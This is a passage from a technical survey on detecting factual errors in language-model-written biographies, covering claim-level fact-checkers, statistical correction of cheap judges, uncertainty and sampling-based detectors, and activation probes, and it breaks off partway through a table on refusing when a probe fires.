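Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced the commercial models in FActScore with open ones, which anyone can run without paying a provider. They tested four as judges on the human-labelled facts. Gemma's scores were closest overall to those from the human labels, differing by 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points for the three systems. Olmo's scores were 11 to 25 points too high.

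Their final version uses Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge. On biographies from ten models, its scores correlated above 0.99 with those from the original software but were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50%, against 73% with the original ChatGPT judge and 60% with LLaMA combined. A high correlation is fairly easy to get when models' scores range as widely as these did, from 17% to 73%, so it doesn't establish that the tool could rank several models that are each correct about 97% of the time. The tool's scores are also not comparable with published FActScores.

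#### Starting from the facts

KGHaluBench starts from known facts instead of the answer's claims. Each prompt asks for three facts that Robertson and colleagues take from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so the software doesn't have to split the answer into claims or search for evidence about each one.

A small model first tests whether the answer implies the fact. If it detects no clear implication, a larger language model classifies the fact as stated, contradicted or left out. When the larger model labels the fact as stated but the small one labels it as contradicted, a further check determines the verdict. The fact-level verdicts agreed with human judgement 87.7% of the time. The fact-level check is simple, but it ignores everything else in the answer.

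### Search agents that compile and check biographies

A search agent is a language model that can run searches, read the results and decide what to look for next. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* to compile the careers of 398 politicians and officials from the United States and other OECD countries. The agent keeps a running report with a source for each claim, and another model then turns the report into a structured list of positions.

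The order of the searches matters because earlier results can supply terms for later searches. For example, an early search on the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim shows that he directed the UN Environment Programme, which the agent needs to know to find his later posts.

The agent's recall, the share of known career facts it recovered, was 31.4 points higher than that of a model that read only the person's Wikipedia page. Its precision was 5.2 points lower, somewhere between 82% and 85%, so roughly one claim in six failed verification. The agent cost about $0.21 per official. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human coder costs $6.25 per finished profile, not including the search for information.

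An automatic judge compared the claims with archived sources, and people who audited samples agreed with it more than 90% of the time. The recall figure needs more caution because Zhu and colleagues had no complete list of true career facts. Instead, they pooled the claims from all versions of the system and kept those the judge verified. Every extra fact the agent found enlarged this list and lowered the recall of the Wikipedia version. The agent found many facts that Wikipedia lacked, but its recall of everything true about these people is unknown.

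In one of their experiments, giving the model every retrieved document in full, about 300,000 tokens per person, raised recall by 8.8 points over Wikipedia, while giving it a selection of about 30,000 tokens from the same documents raised recall by 17.2 points. So when a few short passages lack the evidence needed to check a claim, replacing them with everything available is unlikely to be the best solution.

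### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones

If a cheap checker is biased, running it on more biographies only makes the wrong average more precise. A statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* corrects the average using a small sample that a trusted judge has also checked:

corrected score = cheap score on the large sample + (trusted score − cheap score on the small sample)

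Suppose an automatic checker accepts 70% of 10,000 facts. On another 250 facts, it accepts 170 (68%), while trusted annotators accept 150 (60%). The checker's rate is eight percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected score for the 10,000 facts is 62%.

The trusted sample alone would give a score of 60% with a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the checker wrongly accepted 23 of the 250 facts and wrongly rejected 3, the corrected score would have a standard error of about 2.0 points. Matching that precision with trusted verdicts alone would take nearly 600. These figures assume that the facts are independent, but facts from the same biography are not. The more closely the checker agrees with the trusted verdicts on individual facts, the fewer trusted verdicts the method needs.

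*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the method to several cheap judges with different prices and calculates how often to use each within a given budget. One test used the Gemini 2.5 Pro biographies of 524 computer scientists, with 250 trusted verdicts. The cheap judges were groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite instances that debated whether a biography was consistent with a known fact. At every budget, the new method estimated the share of biography-fact pairs that were consistent more accurately than the alternatives did. Its 95% confidence intervals were slightly too narrow at the largest budgets, containing the target about 94% of the time.

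The "trusted" verdicts, however, were majority votes of five judgements by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the biographies. The paper justifies this by citing an earlier study in which ChatGPT's judgements agreed with people's on over 95% of 100 samples. The experiment therefore shows that the method can cheaply recover Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. Correcting for that model's own mistakes would require trusted verdicts from people.

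The correction also applies only to the average. In the example, it shows that the checker is about eight points too lenient, but not which of the 7,000 accepted facts it should have rejected.

### From a rejected claim to a marked entity

To mark an error in the biography itself, the software must record which sentence each claim came from and then find the words responsible. For a birthplace, comparing similar claims is enough, as GPT-4o did for HalluEntity. The checker accepts Varga's date of birth but rejects her birthplace, so the error must be in "Graz".

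Longer claims make it harder to tell which detail is unsupported. VeriScore keeps the necessary details together, so it might extract "Ilse Varga led the Danube Radio Orchestra from 1988 to 1996" as one claim. If the judge rejects it, the problem could be the role, the orchestra or the years. Song and colleagues define a claim as supported only if every part of it is, so a checker could get a separate verdict on each part. Those verdicts would show that the page confirms the orchestra and the years but not "led", and an entity-only scheme still couldn't mark that word.

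A model could also correct the text and mark whatever changed. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) does the correction step. It gives a language model the original answer, the claims that FactReasoner labelled false or could not verify, and the evidence about the false ones. The model rewrites the answer, and the cycle repeats until the score reaches a target or stops improving. In the Varga sentence, a good rewrite would replace "Graz" with "Linz" and "led" with "played first violin in", and comparing the two versions would locate both errors.

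The rewriting model would also delete the Halm Prize, because its instructions are to remove unverified claims. Marking every deletion as an error would therefore label the prize false only because the page doesn't mention it. To avoid this, the software should record the verdict along with the position, labeling "Graz" as "contradicted" and "Halm Prize" as "unmentioned". A rewriting model may also rephrase correct passages for style, so the software should mark only changes that correspond to a rejected claim.

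## Detecting errors from a model's uncertainty

Uncertainty-based detectors use only the language model's own probabilities or its answers to repeated requests. Unlike fact-checkers, they need no source, which is useful when the subject is obscure and may not have a good one. They assume that a model will put nearly all of its probability on one town if it has learned a person's birthplace, and spread it over several if it has not.

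Using uncertainty to detect errors relies on two weak assumptions. The first is that concentrated probability means a correct answer. A model can assign 95% probability to a wrong answer, such as "Graz", because the training text repeated a mistake or because Graz fits something false earlier in the biography. The second is that spread-out probability means the fact is in doubt. If the next word could be "led", "directed" or "conducted", the three words share the probability even though the claim is the same.

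### Five scores for a token

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores on HalluEntity, their dataset of 157 labelled ChatGPT biographies. A higher score is meant to indicate that an error is more likely. In the table, *p* is the probability a model assigns to a token in the text, given everything before it.

| Score | Formula for one token | When it is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | −ln *p* | The token was improbable |
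| Entropy | −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary | The probability was spread out, whichever token appears in the text |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) | −ln [*E* / (*E* + *C*)] | Alternatives that contradict the token had much of the probability |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | −ln *p* × *R* | The token was improbable and matters to the meaning of the sentence |
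| Focus | *h* + 0.9*a* for keywords, 0 for all other tokens | The token is a keyword that was improbable, or that depends on earlier suspicious tokens |

Suppose that after "born in" a model assigns a probability of 30% to Graz, 25% to Linz, 25% to Vienna and 20% to Salzburg, with each town as a single token. If the model generates Graz, the likelihood score is 1.20 and the entropy is 1.38. The two scores can also diverge. If Linz has 90% and the model samples Graz at 5%, the likelihood score rises to 3.0, while the entropy is low because most of the probability is on one town.

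CCP tries to remove uncertainty about wording from the score. *E* is the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, including the token itself, and *C* is the total for those that contradict it. Alternatives that do neither are left out of the formula. Yeh and colleagues used a small language-inference model to sort the ten most probable alternatives. If "led", "directed" and "conducted" have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the likelihood score for "led" is 0.92, but its CCP score is 0 because none of the alternatives contradicts it. The alternatives to "Graz" are all other towns, which contradict it, so its CCP score is the same as its likelihood score, 1.20.

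SAR weights each token by its importance, *R*, which measures how much deleting the token changes a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning. Deleting "the" changes little, so even an improbable "the" gets a low score.

Focus is the most elaborate method. It scores only keywords, mainly nouns, numbers and names. For these, *h* is the token's likelihood score plus 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, which is roughly the number of options the model was choosing between. Focus computes both after adjusting the probabilities for how rare each word is in general text. The other term, *a*, is an average of earlier tokens' scores, weighted by the model's attention to each token. If an invented club has a high score, part of that score carries over to a year that depends on the club.

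Yeh and colleagues score an entity by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the result depends on where the entity ends. In the example, "Graz" scores 1.20 on likelihood. "Graz, Austria" scores 0.40 if the comma and "Austria" were certain to follow, although the doubt about the town is the same. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests uncertainty scores on biographies of fictional people, instead uses a claim-level CCP, which is one minus the product of the word-level probabilities. This gives 0.70 for both versions. But multiplying lets small doubts add up in long claims. A claim of ten words that each have a 90% probability scores 0.65, almost as high as the guessed town.

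### Results on HalluEntity

These results come from scoring the biographies with Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. The last column applies them to an average biography, which has 120 units, 18 of them false.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC (chance is 0.15) | Precision | Recall | Units flagged, and how many are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% | 74, of which 13 |
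| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% | 93, of which 15 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% | 120, of which 18 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% | 35, of which 9 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% | 31, of which 12 |

Focus, the best of the five, would put 31 warnings on this biography. Of these, 19 would be on true units, and six errors would have no warning. The 89 unmarked units would be about 93% true, against 85% for the whole biography. That could help someone decide what to check first, but it is far from good enough for deleting or correcting text automatically. The likelihood score is close to useless here, since it flags more than half the biography to find 13 errors.

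Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Yeh and colleagues used the labels to find the threshold with the best F1 and reported precision and recall at that threshold. CCP's best threshold flags every unit, which gives an F1 of 0.26. Its AUPRC is still better than that of likelihood and entropy, so its highest scores seem to pick out some errors, while the rest of its ranking seems to provide little information.

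Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other open models, and the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. The AUROC of Focus ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, and that of likelihood from 0.54 to 0.62. Larger models were rarely better. Microsoft's phi-2, the smallest of the 17, had the highest AUROC on every score except Focus. The main exception was Gemma 2 with Focus, where moving from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised AUPRC from 0.28 to 0.40. (The paper's text describes this as a gain in AUROC, but its tables show it in AUPRC.)

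All five scores did badly on biographies with few errors. Where fewer than 10% of the units were false, the best F1 was around 0.2. F1 is lower when errors are rare, even when a score ranks the units equally well, but the result still matters because newer models make fewer errors.

### True names and late errors

The most common failure is flagging correct names. In the examples that Yeh and colleagues print, Focus marks "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*, both of which are accurate. This is probably partly because many names have several correct alternatives. After "she appeared in", any of an actress's films would make a true sentence, so the model spreads its probability over them even if it has learned every one. CCP should help, but only if the inference model classifies another film as compatible rather than contradictory.

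Focus is limited to keywords because errors are more common in them, and it is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from that filter. A rough calculation from the published error rates suggests that flagging every noun, name and number, without using probabilities, would give a word-level AUROC of about 0.63, which would be better than likelihood and entropy. Testing this filter alone would show what the probabilities add, but Yeh and colleagues don't include it among the five scores they compare.

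SAR has the opposite problem and misses many false names. Deleting either word of "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the summary of the sentence, so SAR gives both words a low weight, even though the full place name is important.

Errors late in a sentence are also hard to catch. Likelihood-based uncertainty scores tend to be high for the first few words and lower towards the end, where false words are most common. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, the score was higher for "Fernandinho began" than for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". This is to be expected, because the model conditions on its own text. Almost anything could follow the start of a sentence, but only a few names fit once the sentence mentions a Ukrainian club.

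Focus detects more of these late errors because it passes scores forward. It also wrongly flags more words late in the sentence, because a word can be true even if the model attended to a suspicious word when generating it.

### When another model does the scoring

ChatGPT wrote the HalluEntity biographies, but its token probabilities were not available, so Yeh and colleagues ran the finished text through other models and computed the uncertainty scores from those models' probabilities. The scores therefore measure how improbable the text is under Llama and the other models, which may differ from ChatGPT's own uncertainty. For example, ChatGPT may have assigned a low probability to the name of a town that Llama rates as highly probable, or the reverse.

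Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's own probabilities with those of other models on their GPT-3 passages, where 73% of sentences contained an error. Ranking sentences by GPT-3's average likelihood score gave an AUPRC of 0.83, against 0.73 for chance. LLaMA-30B's likelihood scores gave 0.75, and two other open models scored about the same as chance. LLaMA's entropy did better, at 0.81. HalluEntity may well understate how well a model's own probabilities could detect errors.

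More recent tests suggest the gain would be modest. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) had five open models write biographies of people from the FActScore study and scored each claim using the probabilities of the model that wrote it. Average AUROC was 0.62 for perplexity (a version of the likelihood score), 0.64 for the highest token entropy and 0.65 for CCP.

Results also vary between models from different companies. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the average token probability of a whole biography with its share of correct facts. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

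### SelfCheckGPT: comparing repeated answers

A detector can also work without token probabilities by comparing many generated versions of the same biography. A fact that the model has learned should appear in most versions, while a guess should change from one to the next. This works with commercial models that return only text.

Manakul and colleagues' method, SelfCheckGPT, compares each sentence of the original biography with 20 further samples. Its best version prompts a language model to classify whether each sample, taken one at a time, supports the sentence. The score is the share of samples that don't support it. If seven of 20 samples support the claim that Ilse Varga was born in Graz, the score is 0.65.

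Versions that need less computation replace the language model with a natural language inference model, a measure of similarity between sentences, or word counts. The table gives the AUPRC of some of them. The last column covers the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in passages that also contain something true.

| Method | Sentences with any error | Entirely false sentences in mixed passages |
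| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3's average likelihood score | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Rarest word among the samples | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Inference model | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Language model as judge | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Sampling clearly beats token probabilities on these passages. However, its score of 0.93 is only 0.20 above chance (0.73), and the last column is closer to what a user needs.

Manakul and colleagues also gave the judge the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the samples. The AUPRC hardly changed on the easier task. Wikipedia was better for ranking whole passages, where the correlation with human scores was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the samples. So 20 samples can substitute surprisingly well for a short reference text, at least for a model that makes errors in most sentences.

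### Semantic entropy

Two samples can differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers before measuring how much they vary. Answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, then

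semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

When the model's token probabilities aren't available, *P*(*c*) is simply the share of answers in the group.

The method targets *confabulations*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. It isn't meant to catch consistent mistakes, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. On short questions, its AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings.

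Biographies need an extra step. Regenerating the next sentence doesn't work, because one version may describe the subject's family and another her profession. That variation shows only that the order of topics is open. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim back into questions:

1. GPT-4 splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "Where was Ilse Varga born?"
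3. It answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes the semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

If the claim says Graz and the three answers are Linz, Graz and Vienna, Graz has a share of 1/2, Linz and Vienna have 1/4 each, and the entropy is 1.04. If all the answers agree with the claim, the entropy is 0. If more than half of the answers say that the information is unknown or unavailable, the question gets the maximum score.

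Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on FactualBio, a set of GPT-4 biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of 150 claims, 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than two baselines that asked GPT-4 more directly whether a claim was true. However, the baseline that showed GPT-4 the alternative answers first was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy once the most doubtful 20% of claims were discarded. The size of semantic entropy's advantage is uncertain because the test is small and claims about the same person aren't independent.

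Farquhar and colleagues name the question-writing step as the main source of errors, since some questions miss the point of the claim. The software can also group answers incorrectly. In one of their short-answer examples, the model gave a full date in some answers and only the year in others, and the software put these in different groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain. Biographies contain many dates, so this could happen often. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates 18 new answers for each claim, or 630 for a biography with 35 claims.

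### FactSelfCheck

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, keep SelfCheckGPT's samples but replace its sentences with smaller units. A language model rewrites the biography as triples, such as (Ilse Varga, born in, Graz). The simplest version also turns each sample into triples and gives each fact this score:

score = 1 − (samples that contain the same triple / all samples)

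A more flexible version uses a language model to judge whether the text of each sample supports the triple. On the GPT-3 passages from the SelfCheckGPT study, this version had the highest AUPRC for individual facts, at 0.93. The simple count had 0.88, and SelfCheckGPT had 0.86 when each fact was given the average score of the sentences containing it. Chance was 0.66. SelfCheckGPT did slightly better on whole sentences. GPT-4o labeled the 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia, so the results for individual facts also depend on its accuracy.

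Flagging suspicious facts helped correct the text more than flagging suspicious sentences. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the passages from memory. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual, compared with 25% when it was given a list of suspicious sentences and 31% when it was given a list of suspicious facts. They describe the last result as a 35.5% increase, which is true in relative terms. But the list only identified possible errors, without supplying the correct facts, and 64% of the sentences were still wrong.

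### Why agreement is hard to attach to an entity

Yeh and colleagues left sampling methods out of their comparison because these methods don't score each token. Each sample is a new text with its own order and wording, and may contain nothing that corresponds to the words being checked. If only three of 20 samples support the sentence about Varga, the disagreement could be about her birthplace, her role or the prize.

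The word-count version of SelfCheckGPT identifies a suspect word by finding the one that is rarest in the samples. If "Graz" appears once in 20 biographies and "Linz" appears 12 times, that suggests "Graz" may be wrong. But the count ignores context, so "Graz" would look correct if the other samples mentioned it as the place where Varga studied.

Triples come closer to solving the problem. If most samples contain (Ilse Varga, born in, …) with different towns in the last position, the town is the doubtful part. If they contain (Ilse Varga, played in, Danube Radio Orchestra) where the biography says "led", the doubtful part is "led", which no name-based score could flag. FactSelfCheck scores each triple as a whole, so it would need to be extended to compare positions in this way.

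Shared names can also lead a detector to flag true facts. If half the samples describe Dick Hanley the swimmer and half describe the Dick Hanley in American football, the samples will disagree about everything because the request could refer to either man.

### Newer work on long answers

Bouchard and colleagues compared the main sampling methods on biographies from five models, using ten samples for each. These are the ranges of AUROC for individual claims, taking the best version of each method:

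| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.72–0.79 |
| Network of claims and the samples that support them | 0.73–0.80 |
| Questions about the claim, as in semantic entropy | 0.62–0.65 |

The simple share did almost as well as the network, with far less computation. Using more than five samples made little difference. Versions that treated a claim's absence from a sample as a reason to doubt it did better for every model than versions that ignored such samples, perhaps because a model tends to repeat the facts it has learned best.

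The questions performed much worse than the results of Farquhar and colleagues would suggest. Bouchard and colleagues illustrate why with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question, what her profession was, has several correct answers because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter. Asking whether she was an actor reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which are easier to turn into questions with a single answer.

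Bouchard and colleagues then used the scores to remove the more doubtful half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that removes about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, so it suits a cautious summary but not a full biography. The scores were also badly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the claim is true.

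An AUROC of 0.80 for claims is a better result than 0.78 on HalluEntity, because a claim-level test doesn't include commas and prepositions, which are easy to rank as true. Recent work has therefore made some progress on detecting false claims but little on detecting false entities, since these comparisons only test claims or sentences.

It is also still difficult to choose a score. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on four tasks, including writing long answers about Wikipedia topics. Uncertainty was often only weakly linked to hallucination, and the ranking of the scores changed considerably between tasks and models. They used three small models from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to larger or newer ones, but a score that works on one set of biographies needs testing again elsewhere.

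### Errors that every sample repeats

A model can generate much the same false biography each time it is sampled, even when it is uncertain of the facts. Fan and colleagues describe a model that repeatedly gave a person the wrong profession and a career to match, with little variation between samples. When they asked only about the profession, in a separate conversation, the answers varied, so the context of the biography had hidden the model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues' questions would be less likely to reveal this uncertainty because their prompts include the biography written so far.

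Fan and colleagues' method, IUQ, combines both kinds of evidence. It counts how many of five samples support a claim, asks up to three questions about the claim without the surrounding text, and checks whether the answers contradict the claim or anything before it. A contradiction also counts against later claims, with an effect that fades with distance. (As printed, the formula gives a claim that no sample supports an uncertainty of zero, so the software presumably works differently.)

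Across six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the samples alone. Most of the gain came from the questions. Carrying uncertainty forward to later claims added less than 0.01 in a test on four of the models. For GPT-4o, IUQ reached only 0.75, no better than the network method.

In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) look for fabrication by adding random noise to a model's internal representation of the name in the question and measuring how far the probabilities of the answer's tokens move. In a small test with 12 answers of each kind, the average shift was 0.92 for correct answers, 1.36 for wrong answers about real things, and only 0.21 for answers about things that don't exist. If a birthplace stays just as probable when the name becomes unrecognisable, the model is probably following a general pattern rather than something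 it learned about that person. Because the method doesn't rely on disagreement between answers, it could expose an invention that the model repeats every time. It wouldn't expose a false birthplace learned from the training text, since that answer does depend on the name.

GPT-4o had the lowest claim-level AUROC in both 2026 comparisons of biographies, at about 0.73 and 0.75, and in Bouchard and colleagues' study it was also the most accurate of the five models. This may be because better models make fewer arbitrary guesses, so a larger share of their remaining errors are consistent. The labels could also explain the low AUROC, because both studies count true facts as errors if Wikipedia omits them, and GPT-4o may give such facts in every sample.

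## Detecting errors from a model's internal activations

If a model gives the same false birthplace every time, comparing samples won't reveal the error. The activations behind a false birthplace may still differ from those behind a true one, because the output probabilities keep only part of the information in the activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect such differences. Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's activations, but using it requires no reference source or extra samples.

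### How a probe scores a token

Each layer of a language model produces a *hidden state* for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Obeso and colleagues take the hidden state from a layer 95% of the way through the model and convert it into a probability:

*pᵢ* = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

Here **h**ᵢ is the hidden state of token *i*. The probe multiplies each number in it by a learned weight from **w**, sums the products and adds a constant, *b*. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, *pᵢ*, which is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity. The model already computes the hidden state of "Graz" to choose the next token, so the score takes almost no extra computation and is ready before the sentence continues.

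Obeso and colleagues train their probes on the labels that Claude produced with web search. The usual loss for one token is *binary cross-entropy* (BCE), which is −ln *p* if the token's label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it isn't, where *p* is the probe's predicted probability that the token is hallucinated. This loss penalizes correct predictions when the marked phrase is longer than the error. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final token, "02", may be wrong. If a probe gives that token 0.9 and the three tokens before it 0.1 each, its predictions are correct, but its total loss on the phrase is 7.0, nearly all of it from the three tokens that contain no error.

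Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term that uses only the highest score in each marked phrase. In the example, this term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The full loss is

loss = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ *aᵢ* BCE(*yᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + ω × Σₛ BCE(*yₛ*, highest *pᵢ* in *s*)

The first sum covers all tokens, with labels *yᵢ*, and the second covers the marked entities, with labels *yₛ*. The weight *aᵢ* is 10 inside a marked entity and 1 elsewhere, so that ordinary words don't outweigh the entities. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from every token and later mainly from the most informative token in each entity. The second term is small for a true entity only if every token in that entity has a low score.

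In testing, an entity's score is also the highest score of any of its tokens, so a long phrase has more tokens that could cause a false alarm.

### Linear probes and adapters

The formula above describes a *linear probe*, which leaves the language model unchanged. Obeso and colleagues also train a second kind of probe, which adds small sets of new weights, called LoRA adapters, to the layers below it. The adapters change the hidden states so that false entities are easier for the probe to detect. They also change what the model writes, unless the training penalises such changes.

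The table shows this trade-off for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the modified model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no difference. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Detector | AUROC on long answers | Win rate | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, default training | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
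| Adapters, with a strong penalty for changing the output probabilities | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Obeso and colleagues used the default adapters for most of their experiments, although these made the model's answers clearly worse. The penalty removes this damage with almost no loss of accuracy, so developers have little reason to accept worse answers. They can also leave the writing model unchanged and run the adapted copy separately, which requires a second pass over the text.

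### Results on long answers

The next table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The recall figures are for a threshold at which each method flags 10% of the true entities.

| Method | LongFact AUROC | LongFact recall | LongFact++ AUROC | LongFact++ recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.73 | 34% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.74 | 37% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.68 | 29% |
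| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.93 | 78% |

The probes' lead is large, and it was similar on medical questions outside their training data. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. These samples can differ even when the model has learned the facts, because several continuations may be true. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled answers, while semantic entropy uses none.

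Uncertainty scores worked much better on short trivia questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92. Probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC when tested on the trivia questions. Short answers are far cheaper to label, but probes trained on them lost about 0.10 when tested on long answers, however many short answers they had trained on. Annotating one long answer cost about $0.70, so the 8,000 written by each of the two main models cost roughly $5,600 per model.

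Obeso and colleagues don't report separate results for biographies. The closest figures are for LongFact++, where about a quarter of the test prompts ask for biographies. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found broadly similar scores across entity types, the most common being dates, people and organisations, so the probes have no obvious weakness on the details common in biographies.

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) report results on biographies for a related detector in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. They had Mistral 7B write biographies of fairly famous people, then used GPT-4o to split the biographies into claims and label each one. They used the labelled claims to train an "uncertainty head", a small neural network that scores one claim at a time. For each token, its input is how strongly the model attended to the few tokens before it and the probabilities of the most likely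 tokens at that point.

On 100 further biography prompts, the head had an AUPRC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for an older classifier that uses hidden states, 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for chance. Adding hidden states to the head's input lowered its AUPRC on a validation set from 0.64 to 0.59. Shelmanov and colleagues think hidden states contain so much information about the topic that a classifier overfits to it. The head trained on biographies also scored well above chance on cities, films and historical events, and adding other topics to its training data hardly helped.

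GPT-4o supplied the test labels as well, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. Using claims as the unit also means that another model must extract them before the head can score anything. But a claim can include any words in the sentence, so a head of this kind could flag the claim that Ilse Varga led the orchestra, which contains no false name.

### Reading another model's text

Outsiders can't see a commercial model's activations, but they can feed its finished text to an open model and probe that model instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, testing each one's probe on text from the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probed model itself. Larger models made better detectors, and errors in text from larger models were harder for every detector to find.

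Gupta and Buscaldi found that a classifier can locate the first token of a false span better using another model's activations than using those of the model that wrote the text. On text from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a classifier using SmolLM2's own activations had an AUPRC of 0.36, while one using those of the slightly larger Gemma 2 had 0.47, with chance at 0.02. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because on text from Mistral 7B, SmolLM2's activations also gave a slightly higher AUPRC than Mistral's own, at 0.24 against 0.22. The Mistral result is uncertain because it comes from one training run and 57 false spans, and two of the five classifier designs gave the opposite result. Gupta and Buscaldi note that biographies remain untested.

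*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) presents a detector for systems that write from retrieved passages. A separate open model processes the passages, the question and the finished answer. A probe then averages that model's hidden states over the answer and estimates the probability that some part of the answer lacks support. Trained on about 15,000 answers from *RAGTruth*, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four open models. A single probe worked on text from six generators, and leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02.

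This approach would suit a search-based system that writes biographies, since someone could check its answers without access to the system's internals. But the probe gives one score for the whole answer, which doesn't show whether the birthplace or the prize is the problem. It also tests whether the passages support the answer, so it would miss an error copied from an inaccurate web page.

Finding the unsupported words from activations seems to be harder. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested linear probes on Mistral 7B's hidden states at single tokens of its *RAGTruth* answers. The probes' AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for a method that doesn't use the generator's activations. In a further test on Llama 2, neither choosing the best layer nor combining all 32 closed the gap. The results may differ from those of Obeso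 and colleagues because the type of error is different. A statement that is missing from the supplied passages can still be something the model learned thoroughly in training, and the model's activations may then look normal.

### What the false alarms mean for one biography

Take the best LongFact result, a probe that finds 72% of false entities and flags 10% of true ones. In a biography with 40 entities, 2 of them false, it would flag 0.72 × 2 = 1.4 false entities and 0.10 × 38 = 3.8 true ones. Nearly three out of four warnings would be wrong. The same probe looks much better on a less accurate biography:

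| False entities out of 40 | False entities flagged | True entities flagged | Warnings that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 28% |

The last row applies to current models, since gpt-5-thinking's error rate without browsing implies about 1.5 errors in 40 claims. The probe would have to flag fewer than 4% of true entities, with the same recall, for half its warnings in that row to be right.

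Measurements show the same effect. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.76 across all their test answers, about 35% of which contained an error. Its F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from the two generators with error rates near 10%.

The table may also overstate how well the probe detects errors. Obeso and colleagues scored only the entities that Claude had marked, so the scores leave out false alarms on other words and any errors that Claude overlooked. A user has no such list and would see every alarm.

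#### Refusing when the probe fires

A system could also stop generating as soon as any token's score exceeds a threshold and answer "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Per 1,000 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
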